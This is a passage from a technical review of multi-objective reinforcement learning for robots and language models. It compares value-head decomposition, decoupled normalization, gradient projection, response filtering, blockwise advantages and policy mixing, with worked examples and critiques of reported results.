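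- **Approximation error.** Separately trained heads make different mistakes from a critic trained on the total. (If we define the total value as the weighted sum of the heads, the advantages still add up exactly, however wrong the heads are.)
- **A nonlinear utility.** If the goal is to maximize the smaller of two returns, for example, a fixed weighted sum is the wrong objective.

### Why every head must evaluate the same policy

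Early methods that learned a separate value for each reward used Q-functions, which predict the return from taking a particular action and then following the policy. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) gives each reward its own subagent with its own Q-function. A central arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum of Q-values.

They found that the quality of the combined policy depends on the subagents' learning rule. Sarsa updates each subagent's Q-values using the action that the whole agent takes next, which leads to a globally optimal policy. Q-learning uses the action that would be best for that subagent alone, which can make the combined policy worse.

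A small example shows the problem. An agent stands between two fruits worth 1 point each, and the episode ends when it eats one. It can go left, go right or wait. If each head learns the best return for its own fruit, the Q-values are:

| Action | Left-fruit head | Right-fruit head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | $2\gamma$ |

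With a discount of 0.9, the two heads' values for waiting sum to 1.8, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. The left head's value for waiting holds only if the agent goes left next, and the right head's value holds only if it goes right. If both heads evaluate what the agent does, waiting forever is worth 0 and either fruit is better. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) notes that later work analyzed this problem as the "attractor phenomenon".

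The two rules differ only in how they choose the next action $a'$ in the target for head $k$, which is $r_k + \gamma Q_k(s', a')$:

$$a' = \arg\max_a Q_k(s',a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a' = \arg\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s',a)$$

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares methods that use each rule. With the shared action on the right, the heads' targets add up to the ordinary Q-learning target for the summed reward.

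Fatemi and Tavakoli argue that a head trained with the shared action has no meaning on its own. That seems too strong for ordinary Q-values, because once the shared policy stops changing, each head predicts the return from its own reward under that policy.

### Hybrid Reward Architecture

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, knowingly used the rule on the left. Their method, HRA, gives up the guarantee of an optimal policy in exchange for values that are easier to learn. The value of one fruit depends only on where the agent and that fruit are, while the value of the whole game depends on everything at once.

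The HRA experiments also included heads that evaluate a policy choosing actions at random. Because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, these heads' values sum exactly to the random policy's value for the total reward. In a game with five fruits on a 10-by-10 grid, they worked better than heads that each learned the value of acting optimally for its own reward. HRA also clearly outperformed DQN, a standard method that learns one value for the total reward, even though both used the same network.

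In Ms. Pac-Man, HRA scored 25,304 points from the usual starting position, compared with 15,693 for the human baseline and 2,423 for A3C, a single-value method that also received the objects' positions. The comparison with A3C doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the reward, because HRA had more knowledge built in. It learned nearly 1,800 value functions for reaching particular places and multiplied them by hand-set points for each kind of object.

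Separate heads also did not solve the problem of scale. During HRA's training, the ghost-avoidance values overwhelmed the others whenever only a few pellets remained, so the agent had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by normalizing the combined value of the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10.

A later method for two-legged robots again used value heads that evaluate the shared policy. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, scaled six rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and weighted each one's gradient in proportion to $\mu_k + e^{\sigma_k^2}$, where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its recent mean and standard deviation. The robot should then learn easy skills such as balance before harder ones. For a pass/fail reward, this rule would give 1.8 times as much weight at a 95%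 pass rate as at 5%, whereas decoupled normalization treats the two rates alike. The paper reports that separate heads beat a summed reward. With the same weights and exact values, the two approaches would give the same policy gradient.

### Heads for exploration, trade-offs and diagnosis

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) has a stronger reason for using two value heads. Its agent earns the game's score plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The discount factor is 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for the bonus. The return from the score stops when a game ends, but the return from the bonus continues across games. A single head could not accommodate both these differences, so the method predicts the two returns separately and then combines them.

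PGMORL (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) keeps objectives separate to find many trade-offs between them. It trains a population of robot controllers, each with different weights on the objectives, and uses a prediction model to choose which weights to train next. The controllers learn with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the critic-based algorithm that GRPO adapts. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that each PPO update still uses a single weighted advantage.

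*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses separate heads mainly to find out why an agent fails. Its method, SAC-D, adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. SAC-D gives the critic one output per reward, trains each output on that reward, and takes a weighted sum of the outputs before improving the policy. The heads predict unweighted returns, so a designer can evaluate the current policy under new weights without retraining the heads.

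SAC-D also includes an influence metric, which estimates how much the agent's preferred action would change if one reward were removed. A reward can contribute a large value and still have little influence if the agent receives nearly the same amount whatever it does.

*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses separate values to control behavior. It masks chosen dimensions when the agent selects actions, which amounts to setting their weights to zero. If masking starts only after training, the remaining heads still predict returns under the old policy, so they can be used to choose a better next action but not to predict the agent's return after retraining.

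In theory, SAC-D should perform exactly like SAC, but its simplest version did clearly worse across eight benchmark environments. One cause was SAC's safeguard against overestimation, which is to train two critics and use the lower prediction. If one critic predicts 5 and 1 for two rewards and the other predicts 3 and 4, the totals are 6 and 7, so SAC would use 6. Taking the lower prediction for each head gives 3 + 1 = 4, which is lower than either total. SAC-D instead takes all its predictions from the critic with the lower total.

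With this correction and a method for handling conflicting gradients among the heads, SAC-D performed slightly better than SAC overall. MacGlashan and colleagues aimed to get the extra information without losing performance, and they don't present this result as a reason to expect improvement.

### When the theory needs a vector

The linearity result depends on a weighted sum. For other objectives, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the utility of the expected returns from the expected utility of the returns. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the vector of returns and $u$ is the utility function, these are

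$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})]$$

Suppose a medical model's responses are scored from 0 to 1 on dose safety and on explanation quality, and the utility of a response is the lower of the two scores. Policy 1 scores (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Policy 2 always scores (0.4, 0.4).

| | Expected returns | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility |
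|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two measures rank the policies differently. Expected utility is the right measure here, because each patient gets one response and Policy 1's response is always useless in one respect. Utility of expected returns suits someone who cares about long-run averages better, such as a factory manager with yearly targets for output and emissions. Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights would never select Policy 2, since Policy 1 has the higher average on both scores.

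To improve the utility of expected returns, an algorithm has to know the separate averages. Write $J_k$ for the expected return on objective $k$. For a smooth utility function, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, u(J_1, \dots, J_K) = \sum_k \frac{\partial u}{\partial J_k}\,\nabla_\theta J_k$$

The weight on each objective therefore depends on how well the policy currently does on all of them. A critic that predicts only the total does not give enough information to compute those weights.

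GDPO fits this description because the arcsine objective it follows in very large groups is a nonlinear utility of the pass rates. It estimates those rates from each group, so it doesn't need a critic for this.

Expected utility is easier to handle when all the scores arrive at the end, as they do with most rubrics, because the algorithm can compute $u$ for each response and use it as the reward. For example, giving credit for length only when the answer is correct needs no vector of values. Longer tasks are harder if rewards arrive along the way. An agent that has already earned plenty on one objective may do best to concentrate on the other, so the policy and the critic also need the rewards earned so far as input.

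### Three critics for a walking robot

In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to walk while moving its arm along a precise path. These goals conflict because efficient walking favors a level body, while reaching farther may require the body to tilt. They used three critics, one each for walking, arm movement and foot timing. They normalized each critic's advantages, added them without weights, and trained the policy with PPO.

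This is decoupled normalization with a critic's predictions in place of the group mean. It operates on groups of rewards, as the dimension-based methods for rubrics do. Each critic learns from a weighted sum of the rewards in its group, so the designer's weights still matter within a group but not between groups.

To test this, the team multiplied all the walking rewards or all the arm rewards by 5 or 10. With three critics, performance barely changed, as expected from the algebra, because separate normalization cancels any rescaling. With one critic, the robot learned only the task whose rewards had been enlarged.

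The test shows that separate normalization saves the designer from balancing the reward scales by hand, but not that a single critic with well-balanced rewards would do worse. In simulation, the robot's hand was off by an average of 1.8 centimeters while the robot was standing, compared with 3.9 for the best alternative, but the alternatives were different controllers, not single-critic versions of the same one.

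### Clipping each objective separately

Ambadkar and colleagues postpone the addition further. Their method, D3PO (February 2026), trains one policy that takes the desired weights as an input. A critic with one head per objective produces the advantages, and D3PO applies PPO's clipping to each before adding them:

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\min\!\left(\rho_t A_{k,t},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_{k,t}\right)\right]$$

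Here $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\epsilon$ sets how far that ratio can move before clipping applies.

The paper proves that inside the clipping range, this update equals the one from a weighted sum of advantages. Outside the range, the two can differ if the objectives disagree. In the paper's example, an action has advantages of +1 and −0.9, both with weight ½, and its probability has already risen past the upper limit. The weighted advantage is +0.05, so ordinary PPO clips it and makes no further change. D3PO clips only the positive part, so the negative part, with a coefficient of −0.45, still lowers the action's probability.

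Ambadkar and colleagues describe this as preserving a signal that summing destroys. But the update makes the action less likely even though it is still slightly favorable under the stated weights. D3PO can also be seen as a stronger pull toward the old policy on actions where the objectives conflict.

The paper also reports that adding the advantages first cancels up to 65% of their total magnitude. But it also proves that this cancellation makes no difference inside the clipping range, so the figure is a poor measure of how much useful information the sum loses.

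The experiments are more persuasive. The table gives hypervolume in units of 100,000. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of trade-offs covers. Each entry is the average of five training runs.

| Simulated robot | Weighted sum | Normalized, then added | Clipped separately (D3PO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 ± 0.17 | 2.67 ± 0.11 | 3.76 ± 0.11 |
| Hopper | 1.23 ± 0.03 | 1.25 ± 0.16 | 1.30 ± 0.03 |
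| Ant | 1.53 ± 0.11 | 1.60 ± 0.19 | 1.91 ± 0.18 |

Separate normalization clearly helped only the humanoid, whose two objectives, speed and low energy use, may vary on very different scales. The ant's objectives were speed in two perpendicular directions. Their spreads were probably similar, so normalizing them separately probably made little difference.

Separate clipping then further improved results for the humanoid and the ant. The size of this gain is less certain, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the middle method applied the weights before or after normalization. If it applied them before, normalization would have partly canceled them.

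In the main comparison, which allowed more training, D3PO reached a hypervolume of 4.03 on the humanoid and PGMORL scored 0.00. All methods had 5 million steps, but PGMORL had to divide them among a population of controllers. According to Ambadkar and colleagues, the original PGMORL experiments used six to eight times their stated step budget.

### Value heads in a language model

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) adds a separate value head to Llama 2-7B for each reward model. Its method, MOC, lets a user choose a trade-off, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% humor, by putting those weights at the start of the prompt. PPO computes an advantage for each reward and multiplies it by that reward's weight in the prompt.

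A second term in the objective pushes the average rewards toward the preference vector itself. On MOC's normalized scale, 1 is a reward's running average and 0.5 is one standard deviation below it. The term can therefore lower a reward as well as raise it, which fits the paper's goal of control but not the usual goal of maximizing reward.

For humor and helpfulness, MOC reached a hypervolume of 14.2, compared with 6.8 for separate models trained on fixed weighted sums. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC reached 10.2 and the weighted sums 9.0. Part of the gap may come from MOC using 11 trade-offs and the weighted sums only five, since adding a point never reduces the hypervolume. MOC also differs from the weighted sums in its prompts and its second objective, so the comparison can't show how much the value heads contributed.

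### Critics and group means

GRPO avoids the compute and memory that a full-size critic requires. Extra value heads need much less of both if they share a network. MOC attaches them to the language model, and each head has about 17 million parameters, or roughly 0.25% of the model. Thirty heads would add about 7%. The walking robot used three complete critic networks, which is practical only because they are tiny.

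Group-based methods have a different drawback, which is that they need several finished responses to every prompt, while a critic can learn from one. The extra responses also serve as training data, and they are easy to generate when answers are short. They take a lot of compute when each response is a long series of searches, tool calls and edits.

The group mean is also a cruder baseline than a critic's prediction. With no discounting and $\lambda = 1$, a critic's advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, the final total minus the prediction at that step. GRPO's numerator is $R - \operatorname{mean}(R)$, and the group mean estimates the value at the start, $V(s_0)$. GRPO therefore works like a critic whose prediction stays fixed at its starting value. In the two-sentence example, if the group mean is 0.90, both sentences get +0.10 before GRPO's division, whereas a critic gives +0.10 to the explanation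 and −0.70 to the dangerous dose.

This difference should matter more on longer tasks, where one bad step can spoil an otherwise good attempt. But it depends on accurate predictions. For a rubric, the critic would have to predict from an unfinished response how the judge will score the finished one, and stay accurate as the policy changes.

Rubrics create a further problem for separate value heads, because each head needs a reward that means the same thing across prompts. GDPO can use one numbered slot for unrelated criteria on different prompts, but a value head assigned to that slot would have to predict the score for a safe dose on one prompt and for a clear chart on another, with no input indicating which criterion the judge will check.

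A critic could read the text of each criterion and use one head for all of them, or it could predict a few fixed dimensions such as factual reliability and style. MOC's main experiments used only two rewards at a time, so they don't show whether either approach would work for a rubric with dozens of criteria.

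## Combining gradients or policies instead of advantages

Methods that use a critic with one head per criterion usually still combine the criteria into a single weighted advantage. Several recent methods combine them later, by merging gradients or even whole policies. These methods are meant to address a limitation of both GRPO and GDPO, which cannot detect when two criteria pull the model's parameters in opposite directions.

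### Same gradients, different coefficients

For one prompt, the gradient for criterion $k$ alone is

$$g_k = \sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_{k,i}-\mu_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Putting each method's advantages into the policy gradient gives, before clipping,

$$\text{GRPO: } \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_R}\, g_k \qquad\qquad \text{GDPO: } \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k\, s}\, g_k$$

where $s$ is the divisor from GDPO's batch-wide step and both sums run over the criteria that vary. The coefficients are positive whenever the stated weights are, so the two methods add up the same vectors in different proportions.

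None of these coefficients depends on the angle between two gradients. GRPO's $\sigma_R$ comes closest, because it depends on how the scores correlate. The correlation between two criteria's scores would equal the cosine of the angle between $g_j$ and $g_k$ if the responses' gradient terms were perpendicular and equally long. But GRPO divides every criterion by the same $\sigma_R$, so a conflict between criteria changes the length of a prompt's update but not its direction.

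### One projection step

Suppose the model had only two parameters, with gradients $g_A = (1, 0)$ for the safe dose and $g_B = (-2, 2)$ for the explanation. Their dot product is −2, so a small step along either gradient lowers the expected score on the other criterion.

Projection removes the part of one gradient that opposes the other. If the safe dose has priority, only $g_B$ changes:

$$g_B' = g_B - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A = (-2,2) + 2\,(1,0) = (0,2)$$

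Adding $g_A$ gives an update of $(1,2)$. A symmetric version also projects $g_A$ against the original $g_B$, which gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the total update is $(0.5, 2.5)$.

The table compares these updates with sums that ignore the angle between the gradients. The effect on a criterion is the dot product of the update with that criterion's gradient. The decoupled rows use the spreads from a group of 16 responses in which one response passes one criterion and eight pass the other. These rows hold the gradients fixed and scale the smaller coefficient to 1.

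| Update | Coefficients on $g_A$ and $g_B$ | Result | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 and 1 | (−1, 2) | −1 | +6 |
| Decoupled, A rare | 2.07 and 1 | (0.07, 2) | +0.07 | +3.87 |
| Decoupled, B rare | 1 and 2.07 | (−3.13, 4.13) | −3.13 | +14.52 |
| Projection, priority to A | 3 and 1 | (1, 2) | +1 | +2 |
| Symmetric projection | 3 and 1.25 | (0.5, 2.5) | +0.5 | +4 |

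Decoupling protects the safe-dose criterion only if responses happen to pass it rarely. Both criteria improve when the coefficient on $g_A$ is between two and four times the coefficient on $g_B$, and projection gives a ratio in that range.

The projected updates are still positive combinations of the original gradients, so a weight of 3 on the safe dose would have produced the same update as prioritizing it. Projection differs from a fixed weight because it recomputes the coefficients at every step from the angle between the gradients.

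However, the priority projection has a smaller combined effect on the two criteria than the plain sum, +3 compared with +5, for a step of the same length. An author who meant the weights to represent the value of passing each criterion would prefer the sum.

### Priorities among a robot's rewards

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, use projection to train simulated robots. Some of a robot's rewards concern the task, such as moving at the right speed. Others, called regularizers, encourage smooth or efficient movement. Their method, GCR-PPO, computes an update in five steps:

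1. A critic with one head per reward produces an advantage for each reward.
2. The method centers each reward's advantages and divides all of them by the standard deviation of their sum.
3. It computes a separate clipped loss and gradient for each reward.
4. If a regularizer's gradient opposes a task gradient, it projects the regularizer's gradient. Conflicts between two task rewards, or between two regularizers, get the symmetric treatment.
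5. It adds the resulting gradients.

Step 2 keeps the relative scale of the rewards, as GRPO does. Munn and colleagues did not standardize each reward because doing so would erase that scale, so handling conflicts between gradients doesn't require decoupled normalization.

GCR-PPO earned more reward than ordinary PPO on ten of 13 standard tasks, with an average improvement of 4.6% across all 13. Two tasks produced most of that improvement, and the other 11 averaged about 0.6%. The gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicts.

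An ablation used two further tasks, running and throwing, with extra goals for style. Compared with PPO, separate value heads alone lowered performance by 12%, and projection without priorities lowered it by 17%. Projection with priorities, which mark some rewards as more important than others, raised it by 41%. On the standard tasks, priorities made almost no difference.

Munn and colleagues describe projection as ensuring that a higher-priority objective is never weakened, but this holds only for a single pair of objectives. When two task gradients oppose each other, projecting a regularizer's gradient against the second can make it conflict with the first again.

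The projections made training up to 54% slower. The number of possible pairs also grows quadratically with the number of rewards, so a rubric with 30 criteria has 435 pairs.

### Separate gradients for a language model

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models with two rewards. It gives each reward its own clipped objective and computes each objective's full gradient. If the gradients conflict, it projects them, either symmetrically or with priority for one reward.

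If the gradients agree, ORPG strengthens the shorter one slightly. It builds a reference vector by replacing each gradient's length with its square root and summing the results. It then moves part of the way from the plain sum toward that reference and rescales the result to the plain sum's length. With the default settings, two gradients with lengths of 4 and 1 and a cosine of 0.6 contribute in a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

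Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to be useful and harmless. The scores come from reward models and are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Separate gradients, projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Separate gradients, strengthening only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
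| ORPG (both) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

The measured conflict rate was zero in the plain-sum and projection-only runs, so projection had no conflicts to remove, and the small difference between their results is presumably noise. Most of the gain came from reweighting gradients that already agreed, which is a surprisingly large effect for such a mild adjustment. A fixed higher weight on the reward with the shorter gradient might have worked as well, but Fang and colleagues report no run that tests this.

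In mathematics, where the second reward was for short answers, ORPG averaged 66.7% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for GRPO and 59.3% for GDPO. Its answers were also longer, at 2,554 tokens compared with 1,568 and 1,392. But ORPG compared lengths only among correct responses. A plain sum of gradients with the same rule reached 66.0%, so this rule probably explains most of the lead, rather than the way ORPG handles gradients.

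### Discounting one objective's losses

Projection protects an objective that an update would harm. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for sometimes accepting a temporary loss on one objective instead. Training can stall at a poor compromise when opposing gradients cancel, and the temporary loss may help it escape.

Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), starts with a critic that has one head per objective. Suppose a token has a negative advantage on one objective. PLC adds up the weighted advantages on the other objectives and divides the total by the square root of the sum of their squared weights. If the result, $S$, is at least zero, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by

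$$m = \frac{2}{1+e^{S/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the discount grows with $S$. It then adds everything into one number, so PLC is a nonlinear way to compute an advantage and never combines separate gradients.

The discount can reverse the sign of the update. For example, suppose a token has advantages of +1 for helpfulness and −1.5 for safety, each with a weight of ½, and the temperature is 1. The ordinary weighted advantage is −0.25. Helpfulness is the only other objective, so its weight cancels and $S$ is 1. PLC multiplies the safety term by 0.54, which raises the total to +0.10 and makes the token more likely. The discount depends on the size of the helpfulness advantage, regardless of how negative the safety advantage is, which is hard to defend for a criterion such as the safe dose.

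On helpfulness and harmlessness, a judge model gave PLC an average rating of 7.49 out of 10, compared with 7.03 for a method that combines gradients. The baselines did not include GDPO or PPO on a weighted sum, so the experiment can't show whether the discount improves on simple addition.

### Filtering responses with mixed scores

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, look for conflict in the scores of each response. They object that GDPO lets positive and negative standardized scores cancel. Their hard filter drops any response that has both. A softer filter keeps a response if

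$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k z_{k,i}\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k z_{k,i}\right|}$$

exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. The method then multiplies each prompt's update by the share of its responses that survived.

In the four-response bicarbonate example, every response is above average on one criterion and below average on the other two. The hard filter drops all four responses, and the soft filter does too because the ratios are only 0.05 and 0.07. The update is zero, as under GRPO, so filtering removes the distinction that GDPO introduced.

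In tool-calling experiments with two rewards, the hard filter was 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate than GDPO on three models. Standard deviations across five runs were 1.6 to 6.4 points, so these gains are uncertain. With three rewards, the hard filter was slightly worse than GDPO on one model, while the soft filter was 0.5 to 2.1 points better than GDPO on all three models.

These filters would discard most responses when the rubric is long. If half the responses pass each criterion and the criteria are uncorrelated, the hard filter keeps 50% of responses when there are two criteria and 1.6% when there are seven. With ten equally weighted criteria, the soft filter keeps 0.2% at a threshold of 0.8 and 11% at 0.5.

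*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the hard filter's decision about a response also depends on the other responses in its group. Enlarging groups from four responses to 64 changed the decision for 16% of responses when there were two rewards and 27% when there were three. About a quarter of the responses the filter dropped had made exactly the right tool calls.

GPDPO keeps the filter but also trains on some of the responses it drops. It finds pairs in which one response dominates the other and the filter dropped at least one of them, then adds a loss that raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Checking dominance requires neither weights nor a group mean, so the comparison doesn't depend on the other responses.

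With two rewards, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 65.0% of test questions correctly after GPDPO, 62.5% after GD²PO, 61.0% after GDPO and 60.5% after GRPO. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 66.0%, 64.7%, 65.5% and 64.8%, in the same order. These are single runs on 597 questions, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The smaller model's score fell to 61.8% when pairs were ordered by total reward instead of dominance.

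Dominance also becomes rare in long rubrics. Under the same assumptions as before, one response dominates the other in 63% of pairs when the rubric has two criteria, 11% when it has ten and 0.04% when it has 30.

### An advantage for each part of the text

The methods for language models above, apart from PLC, still give every token in a response the same credit for a given criterion. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, instead divide the response into blocks and pair each block with one objective. If $T_{k,i}$ is the set of tokens in block $k$ of response $i$, the update before clipping is proportional to

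$$\sum_i \sum_k \frac{A_{k,i}}{|T_{k,i}|} \sum_{t \in T_{k,i}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

In the main experiment, the model solves a mathematics problem and then states how confident it is. Correctness sets the advantage for the solution. The reward for the second block, which states the confidence $q$, is $-(q-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

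The second block needs its own baseline, because each response reaches it with a different solution already written. Resampling that block many times from each solution would give a good baseline but is expensive. Pavlenko and colleagues compare each response only with others in its group that had the same outcome, correct or wrong. An example with four responses shows the effect:

| Answer | Confidence | Reward | Advantage over whole group | Advantage over same outcome |
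|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.195 | +0.075 |
| Correct | 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.045 | −0.075 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | −0.16 | +0.045 | +0.165 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | −0.49 | −0.285 | −0.165 |

When the baseline is the average over the whole group, the update encourages a confidence of 0.6 in a correct answer, because an overconfident wrong answer lowers that average. The update instead discourages 0.6 in favor of another correct answer's 0.9 when the baseline includes only answers with the same outcome.

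The main competing method, RLCR, adds the correctness and confidence rewards before computing an advantage. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the blockwise method had about half of RLCR's calibration error on familiar problems (0.030 against 0.059) and slightly lower accuracy (67.9% against 68.7%). On a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the blockwise method had lower calibration error on familiar problems (0.032 against 0.043) and higher calibration error on hard competition problems (0.126 against 0.092).

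This method keeps track of which criterion earned the credit for each token. But the designer has to supply that information by deciding in advance which text each objective concerns. Pavlenko and colleagues acknowledge that fuzzy boundaries would be a problem, and rubrics have many. A judge could perhaps mark the sentence that gives the dose, but a criterion such as avoiding misinformation applies to the whole response.

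Separate blocks also prevent text in one block from getting the credit it should for its effect on another. In the earlier two-sentence example, the critic assigned credit to the explanation for making a safe dose more likely, but a blockwise advantage for the safe dose would apply only to the second sentence.

### Mixing policies

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* rejects combining criteria before the update because conflicting rewards then compete within the same step. It accurately describes GDPO as implicit reward weighting, since GDPO only changes the coefficients on the same gradients.

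The proposed alternative, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. To choose the next token, it combines the policies' logits, which are their scores for each possible token before conversion to probabilities:

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

All the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. A user can change the weights $\alpha_k$ after training. In a tool-calling test with three rewards, each reward was highest when it was given a larger weight.

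However, the derivation starts from a weighted sum. The ideal positive policy for reward $R_k$ is proportional to $\mu\,e^{\eta R_k}$, where $\mu$ is a reference policy and $\eta$ sets how far the policy may move from it. Raising these policies to the powers $\alpha_k$ and multiplying them gives a factor of $e^{\eta \sum_k \alpha_k R_k}$. In theory, the mixture is therefore the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards minus a penalty for failures. The weights must still be chosen in PRISM, but at a later stage.

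It also does not fully separate the gradients. Each positive policy updates the shared model as well as its own prefix, so opposing gradients still act on the same parameters.

On a tool-calling benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 53.5% accuracy with PRISM, 52.1% with GDPO and 51.3% with a summed reward. Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered PRISM's accuracy by about 0.9 points, to 52.6%.

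The reported gains on science questions are larger, but much of the improvement is in following the required format. The gain for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is also overstated. The paper reports an average of 58.5 for PRISM on one benchmark, but the three scores being averaged have a mean of 47.6. Using the correct mean reduces PRISM's overall lead over GDPO from 8.0 points to about 2.6.

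### The cost of keeping criteria apart

Combining the criteria into a single advantage requires one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) however many criteria there are, while computing separate gradients generally requires one pass per criterion. Projection also requires keeping all the gradients in memory or recomputing them. At 16-bit precision, one gradient of a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 gigabytes, so 30 gradients would take about 240 gigabytes. PRISM's memory and computation grow with the number of rewards plus one, both during training and when the model is used.

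Prompt-specific rubrics make this worse. A batch of 512 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each contains about 3,800 different criteria. Each criterion's gradient would be estimated from a single group of responses, and the angles between such noisy gradients might be uninformative. Sorting the criteria into a few shared dimensions would make separate gradients feasible, but the criteria within each dimension would be summed again.

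A summed reward is also easier to tune and audit. The rubric's author can explain why one response ranked above another from the scores and the stated weights. With GDPO, the author also needs the spread of each criterion's scores in the group. Under projection, a criterion's weight depends on gradient angles that change with every minibatch, so the author can't work it out from the rubric and the scores. Training software can log the projected coefficients, but the author can use them only to explain an update after it has happened.
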